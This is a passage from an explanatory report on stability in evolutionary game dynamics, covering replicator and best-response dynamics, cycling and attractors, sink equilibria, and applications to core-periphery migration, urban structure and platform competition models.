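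With four strategies, the eigenvalues don't determine whether the equilibrium is stable, but the product of the shares does. This product grows at the rate 1 − 4F̄, and the average payoff F̄ equals (x_1 + x_3)(x_2 + x_4), which is never more than 1/4, so the product never falls. It stops rising only when x_1 + x_3 = 1/2, and the population can't stay in such states unless it is at the equilibrium. The equilibrium is therefore stable with up to four strategies. With five, a disturbance spirals outward and grows almost eightfold with each turn, which takes about 33 units of time. Sandholm notes that paths stay away from the edges of the simplex, and that with five or more strategies there is a stable closed orbit between the edge and the equilibrium.

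Changing the adjustment rule might seem to be a way out, since some rules stabilize equilibria that are unstable under others. The game Mismatching Pennies rules this out for a wide class. Three populations each choose heads or tails. A member of population 1 earns 1 if he differs from his opponent in population 2, population 2 wants to differ from population 3, and population 3 wants to differ from population 1. The only equilibrium is an even split in all three. If y_p is the share of heads in population p, the replicator dynamic is

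dy_p/dt = y_p(1 − y_p)(1 − 2y_{p+1}),

where population 1 follows population 3. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −1/2 and 1/4 ± i√3/4. Unless the three populations have equal shares of heads, they move away from the equilibrium and approach a cycle of six pure states. From heads, heads, tails, for example, population 1 switches to tails, then population 3 switches to heads, then population 2 to tails, and so on.

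Sandholm proves that the equilibrium is unstable under every smooth rule that is at rest exactly at Nash equilibria and whose linearization has no eigenvalue with a zero real part. His proof uses only the fact that each population responds to its own payoffs, and doesn't assume that people move toward better payoffs. Suppose we change the payoffs of population 3 slightly, so that the equilibrium share of heads in population 1 becomes 1/2 + ε while the other two shares stay at 1/2. Population 1 must be at rest in this new equilibrium. Because its own payoffs haven't changed, it would also be at rest at that state in the original game.

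A small change in population 1's share, with the others at 1/2, therefore doesn't make population 1 move, so its diagonal entry in the derivative matrix is zero. The same is true of the other two populations, which means the eigenvalues sum to zero. Since none has a zero real part, at least one has a positive real part, and almost every path fails to converge.

A rule can avoid this result only by breaking one of its conditions. The best response dynamic breaks the smoothness condition, but almost all its paths still cycle in this game. The logit dynamic stabilizes the even split if the noise level η exceeds 1/4, because its rest points in the perturbed games are not Nash equilibria.

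Cycling also weakens predictions that don't rely on equilibrium. A strategy is strictly dominated if another always earns more. Under the replicator dynamic such a strategy dies out, since its share relative to the better one keeps shrinking, but other rules needn't eliminate it when play doesn't settle. Sandholm adds a fourth strategy to the rock-paper-scissors game in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −2. The new strategy is a copy of scissors that always earns d less. Under the Smith dynamic, its share keeps returning to at least 10 percent as long as d is at most 0.31. People keep switching to the copy because it often earns more than rock or paper when they compare the two, and play never settles long enough for them to abandon it.

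### Rock-paper-scissors with people

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, looked for these cycles in the laboratory. Groups of eight played two main games. Both had the same mixed equilibrium of a quarter rock, a quarter paper and half scissors, with an expected payoff of 48. In the stable game, wins added 60, 60 and 30 to the payoff for a tie, and losses subtracted 12, 12 and 6. In the unstable game, wins added the smaller amounts and losses subtracted the larger ones.

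Subjects saw a triangle colored by current payoffs and clicked on the mixture they wanted, while their payoffs changed continuously. Each period lasted three minutes. In one version a subject's mixture jumped to the chosen point immediately, and in another it moved there gradually, taking ten seconds to cross from one corner to another.

Under the best response dynamic, play in the unstable game converges to a triangular cycle around the equilibrium. The average over this cycle differs from the equilibrium, so we can use the time average of play to distinguish between the two predictions.

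| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium, both games | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| Best response cycle, unstable game | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| Observed, stable game, slow | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 48.0 |
| Observed, unstable game, slow | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 49.1 |
| Observed, unstable game, instant | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.8 |

Play cycled in the predicted direction, and it cycled the opposite way in a third game that reversed the order of wins and losses. The cycles were larger in the unstable game than in the stable one. In the unstable game, the averages were either between the two predictions or close to the cycle's prediction.

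The theory predicts that cycles die out in the stable game, but they only shrank from period to period, and the population stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium, measured as the distance between the two lists of shares. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjust in steps that are too long. As in the discrete-time models, long steps can keep a population circling an equilibrium that is stable in continuous time.

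The replicator dynamic fits the experiment less well in the unstable game, where it predicts that cycles grow until they reach the edge of the triangle. The observed cycles were smaller than even the best response dynamic predicts. A best response dynamic with a lot of noise predicts cycles of about the right size.

Cason and colleagues found no clear cycles in the stable game when subjects chose in separate nine-second rounds. But they counted how often the population crossed one line in the triangle, and counts over the whole triangle show cycles in that game too.

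### Attractors in place of equilibria

If play never settles, an analyst can still predict the set of states it keeps returning to. An attractor is a closed set of states that all paths starting nearby outside it approach at a uniform rate but never reach, and that paths starting inside it never leave. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is an attractor with one state, and the closed orbit of the hypercycle is an attractor with many.

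Attractors, unlike equilibria in general, persist when the payoffs or the adjustment rule change slightly. An attractor may change shape, but some attractor remains close to it, and its basin doesn't suddenly shrink. Sandholm uses this to analyze a game by Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels. It has four strategies arranged in a circle, and each earns −1 against the one opposite and a small amount ε against the one before it. If ε = 0, the game has a potential, which is highest where everyone uses the same strategy or the population mixes two neighboring ones. These states are all equilibria and form a closed loop, which is an attractor under continuous rules that satisfy positive correlation and rest only at equilibria.

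If ε is slightly positive, every equilibrium on the loop disappears, because the next strategy around the circle now earns more. The only equilibrium left is equal shares. But an attractor must remain near the loop, so most paths end up circling there, far from equal shares. An analyst who looked only for equilibria would therefore usually predict the wrong outcome.

Attractors may be much less orderly than a cycle. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites numerical studies in which chaos is typical, and a proof that replicator paths in two-player games can be as irregular as the Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos. In a chaotic attractor, two populations that start in nearly the same state soon behave differently, so we can use the attractor to predict where play may go but not when.

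### Is there a rule that always reaches equilibrium?

Milionis and colleagues also proved an impossibility theorem, whose final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. It covers every deterministic rule in which the next state depends continuously on the current state alone. For some games, no such rule leads from every starting point to the Nash equilibria in the strong sense the theorem uses.

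One example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors by Kohlberg and Mertens, with two players and three strategies each. Its equilibria form a loop with six sides. The loop has Euler characteristic 0, while the whole space of states has Euler characteristic 1. These would have to be equal if a rule moved every state toward the loop at a uniform rate, so any rule that makes the loop an attractor must leave some states from which play never reaches it.

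The game is a special case, because a slight change in payoffs breaks up the loop. Milionis and colleagues therefore extended the result to approximate equilibria, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the extended result holds when that amount is at most about 0.09, and it no longer depends on the payoffs being exact.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, show that whether a convergent rule exists depends on how convergence is defined. Their theorem requires the rule to have a Lyapunov function that is constant on each connected set of equilibria, and to be at rest at every equilibrium. If every path need only end at some equilibrium, a trivial rule works in every game, which is to choose one equilibrium and move straight toward it from any starting point. In almost all games,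 equilibria are isolated, and this kind of rule can also meet the theorem's requirements if it slows to a stop at the other equilibria.

This is hardly learning, since the players have to know the equilibrium before they start. Computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for finding an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, because of this, any rule that converges in every game must involve steps too hard to compute. They prove the conjecture for two families of rules and give reasons why the usual methods may not settle it in general. The rules compared earlier in this report are all easy to compute, so if the conjecture is true, each of them fails to converge in some game.

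### Sink equilibria

The preference graph is one attempt to find attractors from the payoffs without solving the dynamic. It has a point for every combination of pure strategies and an arrow wherever one player, by switching alone, would do at least as well. A sink equilibrium is a group of points that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. A strict equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one point. In Mismatching Pennies, the six points of the cycle form a sink equilibrium.

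Papadimitriou and Piliouras suggested in 2019 that sink equilibria serve as a proxy for the attractors of the replicator dynamic. Researchers later conjectured, more specifically, that each attractor contains exactly one sink equilibrium and that each sink equilibrium lies in an attractor. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames proved that every attractor contains at least one sink equilibrium, but Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved the conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (2025).

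Their three-player example contains a small game in which each player has two strategies, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose the second strategy and 0 otherwise. Start where all choose the first. A single switch raises everyone's payoff to 1, and no single player would switch after that, so no chain of arrows leads to the state where all three choose the second strategy. The replicator dynamic also allows all three to drift together. If each plays the second strategy with probability w, then

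dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²,

which is positive except at 0, 1/2 and 1. Play drifts from all-first to the even mixture, and a slight push beyond it sends play on to all-second. An attractor that contains the all-first state must attract everything near it, so it must contain the all-second state too. Biggar and Papadimitriou place this small game inside a larger one where the two states belong to different sink equilibria. A single attractor then contains both.

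The all-first state belongs to a sink equilibrium of the whole game but is a local source, meaning that in some smaller part of the game every deviation from it raises the deviating player's payoff. A sink equilibrium with a local source is too small to be an attractor by itself. Biggar and Papadimitriou found a condition that rules this problem out in two-player games. It concerns each two-by-two part of the game with exactly three of its four states in the sink equilibrium. If payoff gains in these parts pull play toward the three states strongly enough, the sink equilibrium and the mixtures it spans form an attractor.

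Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, prove that a sink equilibrium consisting of a single cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic whatever the sizes of the payoffs. This covers Mismatching Pennies and a two-player game of Lloyd Shapley's in which fictitious play circles through six states forever. They also prove that a cycle is stable under the best response dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, so for this kind of outcome, at least, the prediction doesn't depend on which of the two rules people follow. They give a fast test for stability based on eigenvalues.

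For more complicated sets, the arrows can rule out stability but can't always establish it. In *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) prove that under the replicator dynamic and related learning rules, the pure states in any asymptotically stable set must be closed under better replies. They also construct a three-player game with a set of pure states that is closed in this way but unstable. The stability of such a set therefore depends on the sizes of gains and losses, and they give a condition on these sizes that guarantees stability for any number of players.

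An attractor can also be far larger than the set where play ends up. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with two strategies for one player and three for the other, in which one of the three is dominated. The dominated strategy dies out from every state where all strategies are in use. But the time this takes grows without bound as the initial share of the strategy that dominates it shrinks, so the convergence isn't uniform, and the only attractor is the whole space. That prediction is of no use to an economist because it excludes nothing, and a weaker notion of attraction would do better here.

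Nobody knows whether every sink equilibrium that is not an attractor contains a local source. In the unstable example of Abbadi and colleagues, no pure state is a local source, but a mixed state is, so it is not a counterexample.

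## How is the test used in economic models, and what does it assume there?

Economists also apply stability tests to models not written as games. In these models, workers choose a region, firms a district, and internet users a platform. Each choice is a strategy, and its payoff is a real wage, a profit or a utility that depends on what others have chosen. The best-known case comes from regional economics, where the replicator dynamic is the migration equation.

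### Workers who move between two regions

Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, showed how a country can split into an industrial core and an agricultural periphery even if its regions start out identical. In the model, farmers are split evenly between two regions and can't move, but manufacturing workers can. Each firm makes its own variety of good and has a fixed cost, so it produces in one place. Shipping is costly, so T units must leave one region for one unit to arrive in the other.

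A region with more manufacturing workers is a larger market for firms, and goods cost less there because fewer have to be shipped in. Both effects attract more workers. But firms there also compete more closely for local customers, and farmers in the other region are expensive to supply. These two effects encourage manufacturing to spread across both regions.

Let λ be the share of manufacturing workers in region 1, and let ω_1 and ω_2 be the real wages in the two regions. In the version that Masahisa Fujita, Krugman and Anthony Venables set out in their 1999 book *The Spatial Economy*, a region gains workers if its real wage is above the average and loses them if it is below. Leaving out a constant for speed,

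dλ/dt = λ(ω_1 − ω̄) = λ(1 − λ)(ω_1 − ω_2),

where ω̄ is the average real wage. This is the replicator dynamic, with regions as strategies and real wages as payoffs. Tabata, Eshima and Sakai (2015), in *Existence and computation of solutions to the initial value problem*, treat the model explicitly as an evolutionary game, and Saraiva and Correia-da-Silva (2023), in *Exogenous regional productivity asymmetries in a core-periphery model*, use the replicator dynamic by name for the migration of skilled workers.

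### Break points and sustain points

Suppose that all manufacturing workers live in region 1 and, in suitable units, earn a real wage of 1. Let μ be the share of income that people spend on manufactures, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily they replace one variety with another. A worker who moved to region 2 alone would earn ω_2, where

ω_2^σ = T^(−μσ) · [ (1 + μ)/2 · T^(1−σ) + (1 − μ)/2 · T^(σ−1) ].

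The factor in front reflects the higher cost of living in region 2, which imports its manufactures. Inside the bracket, the first term comes from sales to the core, which require shipping, and the second from sales to local customers, for whom every other firm's goods are expensive. Concentration is a strict equilibrium if ω_2 < 1, and its eigenvalue is ω_2 − 1. The sustain point is the transport cost at which ω_2 = 1.

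An even split is always an equilibrium, because the regions are then identical. By the formula for two strategies, its eigenvalue is a quarter of the rate at which ω_1 − ω_2 changes with λ. It turns positive when T falls below the break point, which satisfies

T^(σ−1) = (ρ + μ)(1 + μ) / [(ρ − μ)(1 − μ)], with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

*The Spatial Economy* illustrates the model with μ = 0.4 and σ = 5. The break point is then 1.63 and the sustain point 1.81. Between them, both the even split and concentration are stable.

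| Transport cost T | Eigenvalue at the even split | Eigenvalue at concentration | Stable states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | −0.112 | +0.059 | Even split |
| 1.7 | −0.015 | −0.022 | Even split and concentration in either region |
| 1.5 | +0.021 | −0.059 | Concentration in either region |

At T = 1.7 there are two more equilibria, with about 83.5 percent of the workers in one region or the other. They are unstable and separate the basins of attraction. If between 16.5 and 83.5 percent of workers start in region 1, the population moves to an even split.

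The distribution of workers therefore depends on past as well as current transport costs. If T falls gradually from 2.1, workers stay evenly spread until it reaches 1.63 and then gather in one region. If T later rises, they stay concentrated until it reaches 1.81. An economist who observed only T = 1.7 could not predict the pattern from the model without knowing the economy's history.

The range of transport costs that permits concentration depends on the rest of the model. In *Economic Geography and Structural Change* (2024), concentration is an equilibrium at every transport cost if the elasticity of substitution is at most 2 and labor productivity is high enough. With more than two regions, the sustain point is where the excess payoff of some empty region reaches zero. *Bifurcation mechanism at a sustain point of a long narrow economy* (2026) uses the replicator dynamic on a line of towns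 to study how small cities then emerge around a large central one. *Convergence of Global Solutions to the Cauchy Problem for the Replicator* (Tabata and Eshima, 2016) proves convergence for any number of regions if workers start out sufficiently concentrated in one of them.

### Firms and commuters in a city

Firms in a city benefit from being near one another, but workers then have to commute to them. *Equilibrium Refinement for a Model of Non-monocentric Internal Structures of Cities* (Osawa and Akamatsu, 2019; *Journal of Economic Theory*, 2020) shows that a standard model of this trade-off is a potential game. The paper selects equilibria by maximizing the potential instead of computing eigenvalues.

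Their simplest city has two cells. Suppose that the cells are equally large, that each firm employs one worker, and that firms and homes each take up half of the land. A firm's output is the mass of firms in its own cell plus d times the mass in the other, where d < 1, and commuting between the cells costs t. If cell 1 contains u more than half of the firms, 2u workers must commute, and the potential is

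g = (1 − d)u² − 2t|u|,

plus a constant. Here u lies between −1/4 and 1/4, since the total mass of firms is 1/2.

The even pattern, u = 0, is a local maximum for every positive t. Full separation of firms from homes, u = ±1/4, is a local maximum when t < (1 − d)/4. With d = 0.1, a value Osawa and Akamatsu use, both patterns are locally stable for any positive t below 0.225. Eigenvalues would not help at the even pattern, because payoffs jump there. Once cell 1 has slightly too many firms, it must attract commuters, so its wages and rents each rise by t.

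Keeping only the local maxima of the potential removes many equilibria. A city with three cells around a circle can have 25 equilibria, of which at most seven are local maxima: the even pattern and six versions of a single business center. As in other potential games, these local maxima are stable under the standard dynamics, including the replicator dynamic.

To choose among the remaining patterns, Osawa and Akamatsu use the global maximum of g. In the two-cell city, this is full separation when t is below 0.1125 and the even pattern when t is above it. They justify the choice by stochastic stability, where rare mistakes move the population between equilibria, or by models in which people foresee the future. Global maximization therefore needs a long time horizon or farsighted people, and the replicator dynamic provides neither. *Most likely retail agglomeration patterns* (2020) applies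 the same criterion to shops and reports that it gives an unambiguous prediction where local stability does not.

### Users who choose between platforms

Zhang (2025) uses "stable" for a different test in *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content*. Users choose between two platforms based on the number of other users, the quality of what they post and the amount of advertising. Those who care most about quality also post the best content, so a small platform can survive by attracting them.

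Let β be the smaller platform's share of users. At an equilibrium where both platforms have users,

β(1 − 2β) = c,

where c depends on the difference in advertising and on how closely a user's taste for quality matches the quality of his posts. If c = 0.08, the smaller platform has either 10 or 40 percent of the users. To choose between these equilibria, Zhang supposes that users expect some share β, choose their best platform, and then expect the share that results. Each round changes β to c/(1 − 2β). An error in β is multiplied by 0.25 per round near 10 percent and by 4 near 40 percent, so only the first equilibrium is stable.

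This is a best response iteration, in which everyone reconsiders at once. In Zhang's model, the result would be the same if people moved gradually toward their best choice, because a larger expected share for the small platform always leads to a larger actual share. In other games the two procedures can give different results. In an example from Milchtaich, players 1 and 2 choose numbers x_1 and x_2 and receive payoffs −x_1² + 3x_1x_2 and −x_2²/2 − x_1x_2. The only equilibrium is x_1 = x_2 = 0. If both players gradually adjust their numbers in the direction that raises their own payoffs, they return to the equilibrium. If they take turns jumping to their best replies, player 1 chooses 1.5x_2 and player 2 chooses −x_1, so the deviation grows by half in each round.

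When each platform has a stable equilibrium in which it leads, Zhang assumes that users join a focal platform, for instance the one that had a monopoly before the other entered, so the outcome again depends on history. Zhang then concludes that the advertising competition ends with c = 1/8. But at that value the two equilibria for β merge at 1/4, and the merged equilibrium fails the stability test. If the smaller platform has slightly more than a quarter of the users, its share grows each round until it overtakes the other.

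### Is the adjustment rule part of the model?

In the core-periphery model, the equations for wages and prices follow from the maximizing choices of consumers and firms. Economists add the migration equation to this otherwise complete model without deriving it from those choices, and critics have called it ad hoc. The model also assumes that everything except migration adjusts immediately, including the number of firms in each region, although free entry can itself be unstable. *City formation by dual migration of firms and workers* (2023) relaxes this assumption by modeling the migration of firms as well as workers.

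One defense of the replicator dynamic is to derive it from how people behave. Da Silveira and Sanson (2013) do this for the Harris–Todaro model of migration from the countryside to cities. In that model, the urban wage is higher than the rural wage but some urban workers are unemployed, and migration stops when the expected urban wage equals the rural wage. The original version assumed only that workers move toward the higher expected wage. Da Silveira and Sanson replace this assumption with a replicator dynamic derived from imitation and learning among workers.

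As a made-up example, suppose that the rural wage is 1, the urban wage is 2, and there are urban jobs for 30 percent of all workers. If a share u > 0.3 lives in the city, the expected urban wage is 0.6/u, and

du/dt = u(1 − u)(0.6/u − 1) = (1 − u)(0.6 − u).

The population converges to u = 0.6, where half of the city's workers are unemployed.

The migration equation can also follow from maximization. Suppose that moving m workers per unit of time costs m²/(2kλ(1 − λ)) in total, where k is a constant. The last mover then pays m/(kλ(1 − λ)). If workers expect today's wage gap to last forever and discount the future at rate θ, moving is worth (ω_1 − ω_2)/θ, and they move until the two are equal:

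m = (k/θ) λ(1 − λ)(ω_1 − ω_2).

This is again the replicator dynamic, but the cost function includes the factor λ(1 − λ) by assumption, so the derivation explains less than it seems to.

A stronger defense is that the stability results often don't depend on the adjustment rule. With two regions, every continuous-time rule that moves workers toward the higher real wage gives the same break and sustain points. With many regions, concentration in one is a strict equilibrium when trade costs are below the sustain point, so it is stable under all the standard rules.

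An even spread of workers over regions equally spaced around a circle is also robust. The effect of an extra worker in region i on the real wage in region j depends only on the distance between the two regions, so the matrix D of payoff derivatives is symmetric. At equal shares, the replicator eigenvalues are those of D divided by the number of regions. If these eigenvalues are all negative, D is negative definite in tangent directions and the even spread is a regular ESS.

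This argument assumes that regions have equivalent positions. Barbero and Zofío (2012), in *The multiregional core-periphery model*, compare break and sustain points across networks that range from a ring to a star, where one region is central. For an equilibrium in a network where regions' positions differ, an economist would have to check separately whether the migration rule matters.

### People who look ahead

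The migration equation assumes that workers respond to today's real wages. But as a region grows, its real wage changes, and workers who understand the model can predict this. In 1995 Akihiko Matsui and Kiminori Matsuyama studied coordination games in which people foresee the path of play but can change strategy only at random times.

The running example shows what difference foresight makes. Suppose that everyone plays the first strategy, which pays 1, and that each person can revise once per unit of time on average. If everyone who revises from now on chooses the second strategy, the share on the first is e^(−t) after time t, and the second strategy's advantage is 2 − 3e^(−t). Someone who revises now keeps his choice until his next chance to revise. With a discount rate of θ, his expected gain from choosing the second strategy is

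∫₀^∞ e^(−(1+θ)t) (2 − 3e^(−t)) dt = 2/(1 + θ) − 3/(2 + θ).

This is positive if θ < 1. The first few people to switch lose initially but gain later as others follow. The population can therefore leave a strict equilibrium without any disturbance. The same calculation in the other direction gives 1/(1 + θ) − 3/(2 + θ), which is always negative, so people don't leave the second equilibrium in this way.

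Matsui and Matsuyama proved that foresight selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-strategy coordination games when people are patient enough. That equilibrium is not always the better one. In the stag hunt described earlier, for example, farsighted hunters can stop hunting stag.

Two papers of 1991, Krugman's *History versus Expectations* and Matsuyama's *Increasing Returns, Industrialization, and Indeterminacy of Equilibrium*, had asked when expectations can override the starting point. Krugman's condition has a simple form near an unstable equilibrium such as the even split at T = 1.5. Let g be the rate at which a deviation grows if workers expect the current wage gap to last. With perfect foresight, the eigenvalues m solve

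m² − θm + gθ = 0.

If the growth rate of a deviation, g, is less than a quarter of the discount rate, θ, the eigenvalues are real, and the region that starts with more workers attracts the rest. If g > θ/4, the eigenvalues are complex, and paths spiral outward. From the same starting point near the even split, the workers can then end up in either region, depending on what they expect each other to do. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, this happens if a deviation grows by more than 1.25 percent a year, and so doubles in less than about 55 years.

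Foresight doesn't move the break point. If T is above 1.63, the term gθ is negative, so one eigenvalue is negative and one is positive. From each starting point near the even split, a path then leads back to it. Foresight does threaten the prediction that a population stays at a locally stable equilibrium when another one is available. Osawa and Akamatsu cite work by Daisuke Oyama in which foresight selects the global maximum of the potential in a model of this type. With two regions, the integral of the wage gap is always a potential. Numerical integration for μ = 0.4 and σ = 5 shows that concentration has the higher potential when T is below about 1.70, and the even split has the higher potential when T is above it. Foresight would then select one pattern at nearly every transport cost in the range where both are locally stable.

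Defenders of the simpler test can answer that leaving a strict equilibrium requires a very demanding belief, because everyone who revises must expect all later revisers to switch too. Staying put is just as consistent with foresight. Van Huyck's groups, for example, never left their first median, even where another number would have paid everyone more. Foresight is more plausible when a government or large company announces a plan that people believe, since the announcement can coordinate their expectations.

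### Does stability guarantee sensible predictions?

Comparative statics is the study of how an equilibrium changes when something such as a tax, a cost or a preference changes. Paul Samuelson observed that the conditions that make an equilibrium stable are often the same ones that give the expected comparative statics results, and he called this the correspondence principle. For example, suppose a price rises when demand exceeds supply. The equilibrium is stable if a higher price reduces excess demand, and under the same condition an increase in demand raises the equilibrium price.

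The principle holds in the two-region model. If a subsidy raises the real wage in region 1 by 0.001 at every λ, then at T = 1.7 the stable even split moves to about 51.7 percent in region 1. The unstable equilibrium at 83.5 percent falls to about 82.4 percent, even though the subsidy favors region 1. This equilibrium is the lower boundary of the basin in which everyone ends up in region 1, so the subsidy makes it easier for region 1 to attract everyone.

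With three strategies, stability under the replicator dynamic no longer guarantees a normal result. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, asks what happens if players become more altruistic, so that each maximizes his own payoff plus r times his opponent's. His counterexample has the payoff matrix with rows (0, 3, −2), (−2, 0, 2) and (1, −1, 0). The only equilibrium mixes all three strategies, and each player's own payoff at it is

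π(r) = (2(1 − r)² − r) / (29(1 − r)² − 5r).

| Altruism r | Own payoff at equilibrium |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.069 |
| 0.25 | 0.058 |
| 0.4 | 0.038 |

The equilibrium is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamic for every r between −1 and 0.5, but everyone becomes worse off as they care more about one another. Milchtaich also gives a game in which the equilibrium is unstable and altruism raises payoffs.

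To see why, let A be the payoff matrix and v the rate at which the equilibrium shares change as r rises. All strategies must remain equally good for the altruistic players. Differentiating this condition gives

dπ/dr = −(1 − r²) v′Av.

Payoffs therefore rise if v′Av is negative, as it always is at an interior ESS. In the counterexample, v′Av is positive, about 0.023 at r = 0, because players mainly move from the third strategy to the first, and such moves reinforce themselves. The equilibrium is stable but is not an ESS, like the centre of Zeeman's game.

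Milchtaich concludes that the correspondence principle requires static stability, which depends only on payoffs and for matrix games is the same as the ESS condition. He calls a law of motion "extraneous" to the game. But static stability doesn't guarantee that people return to an equilibrium. In his example of two players who choose numbers, the equilibrium is statically stable, yet players who take turns choosing best replies move further and further away from it. An economist who wants both a return after disturbances and normal comparative statics in a matching game is safer checking the regular ESS condition. It guarantees both for small changes in r, and when there are only two strategies, every linearly stable equilibrium satisfies it.
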